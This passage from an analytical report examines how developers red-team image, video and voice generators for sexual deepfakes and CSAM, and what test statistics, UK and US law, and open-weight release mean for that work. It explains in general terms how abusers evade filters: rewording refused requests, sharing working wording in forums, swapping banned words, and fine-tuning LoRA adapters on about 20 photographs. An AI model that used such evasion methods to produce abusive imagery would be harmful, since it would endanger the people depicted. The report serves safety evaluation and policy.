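| ChatGPT Images 2.5 | Other, including fakes of real people | All adversarial prompts on these subjects | 1.64% and 1.53% succeeded |
| Sora 2 | Sexual content without a real likeness | Forbidden videos; permitted videos | 96.04% caught; 3.80% wrongly blocked |
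| Sora 2 | Sexual content with a real likeness | Forbidden videos; permitted videos | 98.40% caught; 2.40% wrongly blocked |
| Sora 2 | Forbidden political persuasion | Forbidden videos; permitted videos | 95.52% caught; 1.33% wrongly blocked |
| Nano Banana Pro | False claims | 30 false claims | 100% succeeded |

The Images 2.5 figures probably rest on very few failures. OpenAI doesn't give sample sizes, but the percentages for sexual content fit a set of 193 prompts, with one failure for Sunburst, two for Flare and four for the older Images 2.0 (or double all of these numbers). With one failure in 193, the true rate could be as high as about 2.4%. OpenAI notes that none of the differences between the new models and the old one was statistically significant, so Sunburst's apparent fourfold improvement may be due to chance.

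The results also depend heavily on the prompt set. In April, OpenAI reported a figure for Images 2.0 that works out to 0.87%. In September, when OpenAI used the same model as a baseline, 1.64% of adversarial prompts succeeded. The increase could reflect harder prompts or a stricter grader, not necessarily a worse model. OpenAI warns that its findings apply only to one fixed set of prompts and one configuration of safeguards.

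Other developers publish less. Google DeepMind compared the picture quality of Gemini 3.1 Flash Image with that of five other models, with margins of error, but its model card contains no results for sexual content or any other content-safety category. Black Forest Labs reports that the FLUX.2 models had less than a tenth of the vulnerabilities of other popular open-weight models, based on about 3,800 prompts. That comparison helps someone choose between open models, but it doesn't show how often attacks on FLUX.2 succeed.

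Voice testing is the least documented. Sora 2's filters scan transcripts of the audio, which record the words but not whose voice speaks them. A message in a daughter's cloned voice saying she has been in an accident would look harmless in a transcript. A proper test would check whether the tool accepts a recording without the speaker's permission, and whether listeners or voice-recognition software mistake the result for the real person. OpenAI admits in *Creating with Sora safely* that "perfect protections are difficult" for audio. Neither the Sora 2 card nor Google DeepMind's card for Gemini Omni Flash gives a success rate for voice impersonation.

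### What a perfect score would prove

Suppose testers send 3,000 forbidden requests to a finished product and it blocks every one. If the requests are independent and each has a true probability *p* of getting through, the probability that none gets through is (1 − *p*)^3,000. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value that makes this probability 5%. If *p* were any higher, at least one request would get through in more than 95% of such tests.

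The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is about 3/3,000, or 0.1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three. At that rate, a million similar requests would produce 1,000 forbidden images. The real number might be zero, but the test can't rule out 1,000. To lower the bound to one in a million, the testers would need about three million requests without a failure.

The rule also works in the other direction. Nano Banana Pro illustrated all 30 of the false claims it was given, so it would probably illustrate at least 90% of similar claims. Small tests are good at revealing a bad safeguard but provide little evidence that a safeguard works well.

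Even the 0.1% bound depends on assumptions that rarely hold. If the 3,000 prompts are really 100 ideas, each reworded 30 times, the test may be little more informative than one with 100 prompts, which would raise the bound to about 3%. The prompts also have to resemble what users will send. OpenAI says its test prompts are far more hostile than ordinary traffic, so the failure rate across all users should be much lower than in the test.

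A determined abuser's chance of getting a forbidden image may be much higher. Someone who gets a refusal can reword the request, try a different photograph or just ask again. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, a person who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one forbidden image, even if they learn nothing between attempts. In fact, they learn something about the filter from each refusal. When they find wording that works, they can post it in a forum. Thousands of people may then send that same request, and it might succeed nearly every time. The average over the 3,000 earlier prompts doesn't predict that request's success rate.

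### Adding safeguards without blocking too much

Engineers use the failures to decide what to fix. They can remove sexual images from the training data, fine-tune the model to resist certain requests, or add and adjust filters. After red-teaming Sora 2, OpenAI changed its prompt filters, lists of blocked terms and classifier thresholds. Cinder tested early, intermediate and final versions of FLUX.2, and Black Forest Labs reports that fine-tuning reduced vulnerabilities by 77–98% compared with earlier versions.

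A retest needs some prompts that the engineers haven't seen. Otherwise they may have fixed only the examples in the test, in which case the score will rise much more than safety does. The Ada Lovelace Institute compares training a model on its own test questions to seeing an exam paper in advance.

Every filter can also block things it shouldn't. A classifier usually gives an image or a prompt a score, and the developer picks the threshold above which the system blocks it. A lower threshold blocks more abuse but also more legitimate work. Recall means little without the false refusal rate, since a filter that blocks everything has a recall of 100%. According to NIST, researchers who test deepfake detectors limit false alarms to a fixed low rate and report how many fakes the detector still catches. Developers could report results for their safety filters the same way.

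Lists of banned words are the crudest kind of filter, because many words have both harmful and innocent meanings. In 2023, according to an article that NIST cites, Midjourney blocked pornography by banning words about the human reproductive system. That would also stop a teacher who wants a diagram for a sex education class. Artists who draw nudes and journalists who illustrate a story about sexual violence have similar problems. NIST adds that people can get around such lists by altering the words or finding others that produce the same picture, so a list may block legitimate users without stopping abusers.

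Developers sometimes count blocking legitimate work as a success. OpenAI thinks religious satire is among the things that "should be protected against", so blocking a satirist's cartoon improves the model's safety score.

Users also run into this problem. In *Veo 3.1 image-to-video blocks wholesome commercial storyboard*, a post on Google's developer forum, a customer complained that Google's video generator had cited child safety in rejecting material for an advertisement. The customer had chosen the permissive setting for showing people. A text prompt failed even after the customer removed every reference to a person, and the error code was in Google's category for depictions of children. This is one unverified complaint, and part of the block may have come from Google's approved list rather than a classifier error. Someone making an advertisement can also use another tool, and a blanket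 rule against images of children is much easier to defend than a ban on anatomical words, given the harm it is meant to prevent.

OpenAI's filters for Sora 2 wrongly blocked 3.8% of the permitted videos in the category of sexual content without a real likeness. At that rate, if 10,000 people made similar legitimate requests, about 380 would get no video. OpenAI has published no comparable figure for either of its 2026 image models.

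### The decision to release

Google DeepMind sends results to an internal Responsibility and Safety Council, which reviews models before launch. Black Forest Labs commissioned a final outside test of FLUX.2 [dev], with about 2,800 prompts, before approving its release. Neither company states what result would have stopped the launch. OpenAI checks its image models against set thresholds for help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, but gives no equivalent threshold for sexual deepfakes. About 0.5% of the sexual prompts succeeded, and readers can't tell whether 5% would have delayed the product.

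The Ada Lovelace Institute heard that test results do not always change what companies release. One interviewee at a developer said growing pressure to launch quickly made it harder to take testing seriously. The institute wants regulators to have the power to block unsafe models.

The institute concludes more broadly that evaluations alone cannot establish that a model is safe. A test that makes a model fail gives only a lower bound on the risk, because other people may find more effective ways to do it. There are also too many possible failures to list. Laboratory results may not hold for a real product with a different interface and users, or after a small change to the model. The institute contrasts this with aviation, where engineers know the hazards better and certify each type of aircraft separately. Several interviewees thought a test makes sense only for a particular use, which would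 favour testing a photo-editing app over the general model inside it.

NIST reports that watermarks and deepfake detectors that withstood one set of attacks have failed against others, and that common tests often leave out known attacks. Red-teaming finds problems but does not fix them, and some small developers cannot afford it. The law also limits what testers may try to generate when checking for CSAM. NIST suggests that they could instead check whether a model can make adult sexual images and realistic pictures of children, and whether it combines other concepts well. Researchers do not yet know how reliably this predicts whether the model can generate CSAM.

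Both publications date from 2024. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that most safety tests covered text and few covered images, audio or video. That criticism is now somewhat dated, because OpenAI and Black Forest Labs have since run tests with thousands of image prompts. The argument about lower bounds still applies, however many prompts a test uses.

Developers mostly accept that testing before release can't find everything, so they also release in stages and keep testing. OpenAI launched Sora 2 by invitation, restricted uploads of video and of photographs showing realistic people, and did not let users generate public figures from text. Other real people could appear only if they had opted in. Google DeepMind has taken the same approach by restricting speech editing in Gemini Omni Flash.

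This reply is strongest when the developer withholds a whole feature. If an app accepts no photographs of strangers, the developer doesn't have to rely on a filter to recognise every harmful edit. The reply is weaker when the developer promises to fix problems as they come up, because the developer may learn of a weakness only after someone has used it against a real person. The first invited users are also unlikely to include many determined abusers, so a first month with few reported problems is poor evidence of what will happen once access is open to everyone.

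## Can developers lawfully test for child abuse imagery and intimate images?

Testers can check whether a model produces fake political photographs by trying to generate them, but generating child sexual abuse material in a test may be a serious crime. Making or possessing such images is illegal in most countries, usually even when the purpose is safety. Developers are therefore least free to test for the most harmful output, even though the EU ban on systems that generate it gives them another reason to check.

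The UK Government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), which explained a proposed change in the law to Parliament, describes companies as "legally blocked" from testing for child sexual abuse material, extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images, or at significant legal risk if they try. It adds that developers cannot tell when their safeguards fail. That is slightly overstated, since OpenAI runs separate evaluations for content involving minors, and a filter that refuses a request produces no image. However, testers cannot know in advance whether the filter will work. If it fails, they could break the law by inadvertently creating an image, as the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds abuse images online and gets them removed, points out (IWF, 2025).

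### What can indirect tests establish?

Developers can compare their training images with fingerprints of known abuse images, as Thiel did with LAION-5B. Removing any matches protects the victims in those images and eliminates one source of the problem, but a model trained only on lawful pictures may still be able to make CSAM.

Developers can also test a filter on written requests while the image generator is switched off. This shows how often the filter recognises a forbidden request, but not what the model would have generated from the ones it missed.

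A third approach is to test lawful components separately, as NIST suggested. It is reassuring if a model can't make sexual images at all, but if it can make both adult sexual images and realistic pictures of children, these tests don't show whether it would combine them.

Testing filters in parts has the same weakness. Suppose a product allows adult nudity and blocks an image only if one classifier detects nudity and another detects a child. In lawful tests, the first catches 96% of nude adults and the second recognises 95% of clothed children. If their errors were independent, and if both worked equally well on abuse images, the pair would catch 0.96 × 0.95, or about 91%, of those images. The developer can't lawfully check that figure, and neither assumption is safe. The age classifier, for example, may rely on school uniforms and toys and do much worse without them.

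Testing for intimate images of adults is easier, because adults can consent. A company can recruit volunteers, upload their photographs and check whether the product generates nude images of them. This is a good test of how an app treats private individuals, but it is less informative about celebrities, who have not volunteered. The method does not extend to child abuse imagery, because an adult volunteer cannot substitute for a child.

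### The UK's testing defence

Britain has started to create an exception. Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) lets a minister make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to certain crimes. The defence covers investigating whether someone built or adapted a tool to create prohibited material, and testing whether people could use an ordinary tool to create it, which is the part most developers would need.

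The crimes listed in section 112 include making and possessing indecent images of children, possessing extreme pornography, and creating or sharing intimate images of adults without consent. The government had first planned a power for CSAM alone. In *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, the responsible Home Office minister, Hanson (2025), told the opposition that the wider version would also let testers check whether models assist child abuse in other ways, such as by giving advice on grooming.

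The Act doesn't restrict who may receive an authorisation. The UK Government's press release announcing the plan, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), names AI developers and charities such as the IWF as candidates. Officials in the Home Office or another department could also qualify, according to the memorandum.

Most of the conditions have not yet been set. The minister can set them in the regulations or case by case, suspend or withdraw an authorisation, and charge fees to recover costs. The regulations can also make breaking the conditions a crime punishable by a fine. The government promised to set up a group of experts to design safeguards that would protect sensitive data, stop illegal images from leaking and look after the researchers' wellbeing. In Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, Hanson promised "strict mandatory operational safeguards".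 Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations, but they do not vote on individual authorisations.

These details will determine how much testers can learn. By the rule of three, a tester needs about 3,000 attempts without a failure to conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%. If the model actually fails 1% of the time, those attempts will create about 30 illegal images. The tester could stop at the first failure, which would come after about 100 attempts on average. That would show that the safeguard is inadequate, but it would give only a rough estimate of the failure rate, making it hard to tell whether the next version is better. Software could classify and delete each image immediately so that nobody has to see it, but then nobody could check whether it classified the images correctly.

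Sections 111 and 112 came into force on 29 June 2026, two months after the Act received Royal Assent, but they only gave ministers the power to create the defence. As of early December 2026, ministers do not appear to have made the regulations or authorised anyone. Until they do, these sections do not protect a developer who produces CSAM during a safety test in Britain.

### New crimes for makers of image generators

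The same Act creates two offences that are easy to confuse with the testing defence.

| Provision | What it does | Maximum penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing defence (sections 111–112) | Lets ministers protect authorised testers from prosecution for listed crimes | A fine for breaking conditions, if the regulations provide for one | Power in force since 29 June 2026; the defence needs regulations |
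| CSAM image-generator offence (sections 72–74) | Bans making, adapting, possessing or supplying a tool made or adapted to create CSAM | Five years in prison | Not in force in late August 2026 |
| Intimate image generator offence (section 99) | Bans making, adapting or supplying a tool for use in creating fake intimate images | Three years in prison | In force since 29 June 2026 |

The offence in sections 72 to 74 concerns specialised tools, which offenders make by training an ordinary model further on abuse images or on photographs of a particular child. Some offenders sell these tools. The UK Government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) states that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers". A general image generator that produces CSAM only when someone gets around its safeguards would therefore normally fall outside the offence. The testing defence is meant partly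 for such generators, though it would also let authorised organisations possess the specialised tools to study them.

Section 99 could affect a wider range of ordinary businesses. It applies if a reasonable person would think that someone had made or supplied a tool for use in creating fake intimate images. The accused has a defence if they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent the tool's use on people who hadn't consented. A company whose photo editor might lead to such a charge now has a good reason to test it and keep the records.

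However, the list in section 112 omits the section 99 offence. Suppose an authorised tester fine-tunes a model to find out how easily its safeguards can be removed, and produces a tool that digitally undresses people. The regulations could protect the tester from a charge of making a CSAM generator, but not an intimate image generator. Section 99 has its own defence for people who act to prevent or investigate crime, which may well cover this tester, but a cautious company lawyer would probably want clearer protection. Ministers can add the offence to the list by regulation.

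### Should testing be compulsory?

Section 111 does not require anyone to test. Rani Govender of the NSPCC, a British children's charity, welcomed the defence but said in the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* that "this cannot be optional". She wanted AI developers to have a duty to use it. The charity is concerned that the companies most likely to volunteer are those that already take the problem seriously.

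Baroness Kidron, a non-party member of the House of Lords, tried twice to add a related duty. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025) records her first attempt, in November 2025. Her second, Amendment 209, came to a vote in March 2026. Its text, in UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill*, would have required providers of online services, including generative AI, to assess how likely people were to use the service to create CSAM. Companies covered by the Online Safety Act, Britain's main law on harmful online content, would have had to report any risk to the regulator, Ofcom, within two working days. Kidron also wanted them to reduce the risk within 14 days, and the National Crime Agency to deal with companies outside that Act.

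In the debate reported in Westminster Brief's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026), Kidron called the government's defence "permission, not obligation". Another peer added that a legal duty would help parents who sued a company for damages. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, argued in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026) that developers should have to check their models before release, because later enforcement happens only once a child is already a victim. He pointed out that the new offence did not cover general-purpose models.

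Hanson gave several reasons for refusing. He said the amendment would duplicate the Online Safety Act and might create legal uncertainty. He also said police and the National Crime Agency should spend their resources on protecting children and arresting offenders. The government had tabled its own amendment that day to bring more chatbots under the Act. Hanson also expected the testing defence to help companies carry out the risk assessments that the Act already required.

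The argument about duplication works only if existing law covers image generators. Kidron said she had offered to back down if the minister could confirm that it did, but that nobody could. Officials had told her that the new amendment covered only chatbots. Hanson still gave her no clear assurance before the vote, and peers rejected her amendment by 145 to 121, according to UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026).

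The Conservative Lord Davies of Gower raised a better objection. Since companies would assess themselves, he asked what standard they would have to meet and what would happen if an assessment was superficial. Kidron replied that Parliament usually creates the duty first and leaves the guidance to Ofcom and the government. That is true, but her amendment required a risk assessment, not a test. A company could have complied with its wording by writing a few pages about its filters, without finding out whether they worked. The NSPCC's version, a duty to use the testing defence, would be harder to satisfy with paperwork alone.

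If every developer had to attempt to generate CSAM, many more companies would create and store it, and it could leak from any of them. Neither side discussed this risk much. A law could avoid it by requiring developers to submit their models to a few authorised testers. The regulations under section 111 would also need to exist first, since otherwise the law might require companies to commit a crime by generating CSAM.

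### Testing under American law

OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and xAI are American companies, and a British defence doesn't protect them from American prosecutors. US federal law makes it a crime to produce or knowingly possess CSAM. The definition includes computer-generated images indistinguishable from pictures of a real child engaged in sexual conduct, and pictures altered to show an identifiable child engaged in it.

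Images of wholly invented children are a harder case in the US. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a broad ban on "virtual" child pornography, partly because producing it abused no real child. Obscenity law can still apply. In Britain, an image counts as a "pseudo-photograph" if it appears to be a photograph, whether or not the child exists. *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* (Gullon-Scott, 2026) discusses this difference for forensic investigators.

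American testers can't safely rely on this difference. They don't know what a model will generate until it has generated it, and the face might belong to a real child from the training data. Federal law offers a defence to people who possess fewer than three images and promptly destroy them or report them to the police. That suits someone who comes across an image by accident, but a tester who generated 30 would not qualify.

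Riana Pfefferkorn, a legal researcher at Stanford, has argued that fear of prosecution holds back red-teaming for CSAM and that Congress should protect companies that test in good faith. Prosecutors may be unlikely to charge a company that was trying to make its product safer. But employees would have to trust every future prosecutor's judgement about a crime that carries a long prison sentence, so their lawyers may understandably advise them not to test.

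In April 2024 Thorn and All Tech Is Human, two American nonprofits, announced voluntary "Safety by Design" commitments. Signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. They promised to keep abuse images out of their training data, to share their progress, and to test whether their models could produce CSAM, but only as far as the law allowed.

Outsiders have little evidence to check these promises against, because the latest image-model cards from OpenAI and Microsoft contain no figures from CSAM tests. Developers have good reasons not to publish the prompts or the images, but a failure rate, or even the number of attempts and the kind of test, would reveal much less.

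### How much AI-generated CSAM is there?

The IWF publishes the most widely quoted counts, some of reports and others of images. A report is a webpage on which its analysts have confirmed at least one abuse image or video. Image counts cover individual files, and one webpage may hold many.

| Period | Reports of AI-generated CSAM | AI-generated files |
|---|---|---|
| January–October 2024 | 199 | 6,459 images and videos |
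| January–October 2025 | 426 | 5,560 images and videos |
| All of 2025 | No comparable figure | 4,512 images and 3,443 videos |
| January–June 2026 | No comparable figure | 6,310 images, not counting videos |

The UK government announced its testing plan under a headline about reports more than doubling, but its notes show that the number of images and videos fell by 14% over the same period. The BBC described the 426 reports as "pieces" of material, which makes the amount look far smaller than it was. The material did become more severe. The most serious legal category, which includes penetrative sexual activity and sadism, rose from 41% to 56% of the files.

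In the latest figures, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports 6,310 images in the first half of 2026. This was 40% more than in the whole of 2025, so the monthly rate was about 2.8 times as high. Videos had risen even faster in 2025. The government's factsheet gives an increase of 26,385%, from a base that works out to only 13 videos found by the IWF in 2024.

AI-generated material is still a small share of the reports. The IWF confirmed 311,610 reports of CSAM of all kinds in 2025, and the 426 AI reports from the first ten months of that year are well under 1% of the total. The true share is probably higher, because analysts may mistake a realistic AI image for a photograph. The counts also depend on where the IWF looks, and they leave out most of what people make and keep private.

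Children's own complaints are a useful second measure. InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми у 2026 році* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Guardian article, gives figures from Report Remove, a service for children who want sexual images of themselves taken down. By early October 2026, the service had received 420 reports that year about images the children believed were faked or altered, compared with 397 in all of 2025.

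None of these counts shows which models people used, so they can't show whether better testing of a particular product would have prevented the images. Some offenders use specially trained models instead of a finished product. The factsheet describes a webpage with links to such models, which could reproduce the likenesses of 128 named abuse victims. Testing the original model with its safeguards on would reveal little about what those versions can do. To find out how easily someone could make one, a tester would also have to train the model further.

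## What can be checked after release, and what if the model's weights are public?

A company that runs an image generator on its own servers can see how people use it and change it quickly. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the company that published them can no longer monitor or change those copies, so testing before release matters most for models with public weights.

### Watching a hosted model

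Every request to a hosted model passes through the developer's servers, so the developer can keep records and look for patterns that a filter checking one request at a time would miss. For example, one account might upload forty photographs of the same woman and keep rewording a request that the filter has refused. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, a user who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of getting a forbidden image. Locking the account after 20 refusals cuts that chance to about 2%, though the person can open a new account. Users also lose some privacy under monitoring, because somebody may have to look at the pictures.

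Automated monitoring finds only what the developer's software recognises, so complaints are also needed to find what it misses. But a victim often doesn't know which product made the image and may have no account with the company. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together AI companies, academics and civil society groups, publishes a voluntary framework called *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*. For the most advanced hosted models, it recommends that developers give outsiders a secure way to report incidents and that they notify regulators of critical ones.

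Some organisations collect incidents from many companies in public databases. One entry, OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026), covers tools on a site that hosts AI models. It consists of a short AI-generated summary and an explanation of why the case counts as an incident. Researchers can use these entries to find failures that recur across products. But entries like this start from news articles, and the press rarely reports cases such as classmates sharing a fake image of a girl. The number of entries is therefore a poor guide to how often a product fails.

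Any change to a model or its filters can undo an earlier fix, so developers need to rerun their old test prompts after each update and add any attacks found through monitoring. Partnership on AI recommends repeating the whole review when an update greatly expands what a model can do, for example by adding video to a text model. Adding photo editing to an image generator would also be a good reason to repeat the review.

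When a developer finds a serious problem, it can restrict the model to fewer uses, suspend it while fixing the problem, or retire it. Partnership on AI wants developers to decide in advance what would trigger each step. OpenAI's changes to Sora 2 mostly followed complaints from well-known people.

### The likeness rules of Sora 2

OpenAI released Sora 2 at the end of September 2025. According to Fortune (2025), much of the strongest pushback came from Hollywood and the Japanese manga industry, and OpenAI announced its first big changes within days. The company conceded that "overmoderation is super frustrating" for users but thought it should be cautious while people adjusted to the technology. On 16 October it announced an agreement with the family of Martin Luther King Jr. to prevent "disrespectful depictions" of him while it worked on better safeguards.

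An agreement about the actor Bryan Cranston followed four days later. OpenAI's policy had required people to opt in from the start, but Sora 2 generated Cranston's voice and likeness without his consent. He told his union, SAG-AFTRA, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Works With SAG-AFTRA, Agencies on Sora 2 Guardrails*. OpenAI expressed regret for these "unintentional generations" in a joint statement with Cranston, the union and several talent agencies, reprinted in Geek Therapy's *SAG-AFTRA, OpenAI, Bryan Cranston Collaborate to Ensure Voice and Likeness Protections* (2025). The Decoder reports that OpenAI strengthened its safeguards for voices and likenesses and promised to handle complaints quickly.

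The two agreements fixed different problems. King died in 1968 and could not opt in or out, so OpenAI needed a new rule. A rule already protected Cranston, but OpenAI's safeguards failed to enforce it. OpenAI's system card gave no success rate for voice impersonation, so outsiders had no warning of this failure.

These changes took about three weeks, which is faster than most regulation. But J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen told Fortune, "That's all well and good if you're famous." A woman whose former partner makes a fake video of her has no talent agency to negotiate with OpenAI for her.

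### What changes when the weights are public

When people run a model on their own computers, the developer can't see their requests and has no accounts to suspend. It can publish a safer version, but nobody has to switch. Partnership on AI acknowledges that developers of open models will "in effect be unable to decommission" systems that others build from the weights.

Users can also add abilities that the model never had. They usually do this with a cheap form of fine-tuning called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Much of a neural network consists of large grids of numbers, or matrices. LoRA leaves each original matrix *W* unchanged, trains two much thinner matrices *B* and *A*, and adds their product:

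*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

If *W* has 3,000 rows and 3,000 columns, it contains 9 million numbers. If *B* is 3,000 × 16 and *A* is 16 × 3,000, the user trains only 96,000 numbers, about 1% as many. The result is a small file, called an adapter, that anyone with the original model can load.

An adapter can teach a model the face of someone who never appeared in its training data. Using model descriptions and online tutorials, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt found in *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) that this can take as few as 20 photographs, a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory and about 15 minutes. A pre-release test of the original weights can't show what the model will do with every adapter people later make.

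### How many deepfake variants were there?

The same study, from the Oxford Internet Institute, counted publicly shared model variants. In the first part, Hawkins and colleagues collected the records of every variant tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models. They found 34,439 variants, with about 14.9 million downloads since November 2022. Four in five of these variants were LoRA adapters. Not all the targets were famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

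In the second part, they examined variants of two open-weight model families, Stable Diffusion and Flux, on Civitai and Hugging Face. They left out rarely downloaded variants and read the names and descriptions of the other 15,349. About 2,080 were meant to depict an identifiable person, and 96% of those targeted women. The 96% figure doesn't cover the larger Civitai set. Most creators in that set gave no gender, but 6,883 variants were tagged "female" and only 99 were tagged "male".

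It is harder to tell how many of the variants were meant for making sexual images. About 14.5% of the Civitai set had the tag "sexy", but only 0.2% had the tag "nude". Civitai banned sexual images of real people, so creators had a reason to hide what a variant was for. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not generate any images, so they could not check. Downloads are a poor measure of harm, since one person might make thousands of images with a variant and another might never open it. The study also left out variants that people trained and kept private.

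Hawkins worked at Google DeepMind during the study, and Google's closed image generators compete with both model families. But the count seems sound. Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, collected Civitai's data separately and found 33,804 adapters that the site had flagged as depicting real people. After merging duplicates and discarding uncertain cases, they identified 8,243 different individuals.

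### What hosting sites and payment companies changed

Civitai had already tried a narrower ban in August 2024, when it prohibited users from offering small payments for models or images of real people. Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, studied 4,847 paid requests on the site from October 2023 to January 2025 and found 323 for real people, 24 of them sexual. Requests for real people continued after the ban. Civitai was supposed to put a notice on them saying that only non-sexual images were allowed, but it appeared on only 14 of the 24 sexual ones.

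Payment companies had a bigger effect. Civitai lost its card processor on 23 May 2025, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the site banned all models of real people that month, citing pressure from payment companies and new laws. A similar site, Tensor.Art, "temporarily" restricted models of celebrities and pornography for the same reason, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*.

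Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, but its users had organised to save them. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how they moved more than 5,000 to Hugging Face under names such as "Test model" and built a separate website where people could look up the original names. The deletions probably still helped, because casual users could no longer find the models by searching Civitai for a celebrity. But Civitai couldn't delete copies that people had already downloaded.

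Developers can also change their licences. Stability AI banned sexually explicit uses of its models from 31 July 2025, and Civitai removed the company's main models from its image generator, according to Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025). A new licence may persuade a business to act, but it doesn't disable copies that people have already downloaded.

Hugging Face relied at least partly on complaints to find such models. When Transformer asked about them in July 2025 for *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, a spokesperson said the company was always working to identify content that broke its rules, and invited people to report any they knew of. She did not answer when asked in a follow-up whether the company was looking for the models itself.

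A year later, the European nonprofit AI Forensics tested image-editing tools that run on Spaces, Hugging Face's own service for using models in a browser. For *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), researchers uploaded an AI-generated picture of a woman and asked each tool, in six plain words, to make her topless. Seven of the nine most popular tools did so, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (2026). Only 3% of the tools in a wider audit showed any sign of checking their output.

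AI Forensics also set up a decoy editing tool that made no images and only recorded what people asked for. Although nobody had advertised it for adult use, it received more than a thousand requests in a week, 73% of them sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person, and almost 7%, or roughly 50, concerned a child. The results come from a single decoy, and Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026), who wrote the full report, note that their analysis relied partly on a language model's judgements and excluded private tools.

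Open weights explain only part of this failure. Spaces runs in the browser through Hugging Face's platform, so Hugging Face could require filters there even though the original developers can't. On 30 July 2026 a senator on the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) asked what, if anything, the company was doing to protect women and children.

### Duties that depend on capability and release

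Partnership on AI's guidance recommends that developers do more as their models become more capable and more widely available. A developer picks one of three capability levels and a type of release, such as open weights or hosted access, and gets a list of recommended practices. Some are "baseline", meaning a suggested minimum, while others go further. Image, video and voice generators belong in the middle capability level because their output may be hard to tell from reality.

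The lists for two quite different cases give an idea of the range:

| | Narrow model with open weights, such as a music generator | Most advanced type of model, with hosted access |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Baseline: internal tests. Further: try to defeat the safeguards by fine-tuning | Baseline: internal and outside tests, red-teaming and independent audits |
| Safeguards | Baseline: build in protections that others can't easily remove, where applicable | Baseline: content filters, usage limits and checks on who may use the model |
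| Monitoring | Further: consider light monitoring of public feedback | Baseline: continuous monitoring for misuse |
| Incidents | Further: notify partners of significant ones | Baseline: open reporting channels and notify regulators of critical ones |
| Withdrawal | Further: consider ending support | Baseline: set criteria for restricting, suspending or retiring the model |

The two models differ in capability as well as in type of release, so open weights don't account for every difference. Still, the developer of an open model has few useful options after release and has to do most of its work earlier. The suggestion to attack the safeguards by fine-tuning is probably the most valuable for image generators, because users will do the same. The baseline request for protections that others can't easily remove is the hardest to follow.

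The guidance originally covered only developers, but Partnership on AI later expanded it to people who adapt models, sites that host them and companies that build apps. The expansion suits cases like Hugging Face, where the host has more control than the developer. But the guidance is voluntary, and a site that barely enforces its own rules may largely ignore it.

### Should developers publish weights before anyone has assessed them?

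Critics of open release mainly argue that it can't be undone. Wagner and Cetinic make this point about Civitai, whose ban came after years of downloads.

Defenders reply that open weights let independent researchers examine a model, and Wagner and Cetinic's own work is a good example. They ran the ten most popular full models on Civitai with the one-word prompts "woman" and "man", using identical settings. The images mostly showed women naked and often showed men in professional clothes. This research would be harder with a hosted product, where the company can filter prompts or replace the model without telling researchers. However, a developer could get much of the same benefit by giving researchers the weights under an agreement before publishing them.

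Defenders also argue that determined abusers have other tools. They can use older models such as Stable Diffusion 1.5, or nudification sites that are still online despite an EU ban. Hosting a model doesn't guarantee that its safeguards work either, as tests of Grok after xAI restricted it have shown. The argument that abusers have alternatives is convincing for a new model that is no better than those already available, but weaker for one that is better or easier to adapt. Uploads of celebrity variants to Civitai jumped in August 2024, the month Flux came out, and by December 44% of new Flux adapters there depicted identifiable people, according to Hawkins and colleagues. The timing doesn't prove that Flux caused the increase, but it suggests that a new release can matter even when older models are available.

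Many abusers aren't especially determined. The people who used AI Forensics' decoy just typed a request into a tool they had found, and some would presumably have given up if the tool had rejected it.

The Next Web summarises the view that a site like Hugging Face shouldn't be held responsible for abuse of these tools, because it doesn't build them or sell them for that purpose, and blaming it would also mean blaming any cloud provider. On this view, safeguards belong in the model and in the law. But users can remove the safeguards in an open model, so preventing abuse would depend mostly on the law.

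The irreversibility argument seems strong enough to justify a delay, though not a general ban on open weights. A developer could offer a model on its own servers for a few months, fix what users and testers find, and then publish the weights. If nothing serious turns up, the public has lost a few months of access to the weights. A hosted trial won't reveal what people can do with adapters, so the developer would have to train some itself to find out.

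### Can safeguards survive fine-tuning?

The most promising method is to filter the training data so that the model never learns the dangerous material. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this with language models. The researchers removed text related to biological threats from the training data, trained models from scratch on the rest, and then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text, which made them more than ten times as resistant as models with the best safeguards added after training. Filtering also worked well when combined with some of those safeguards.

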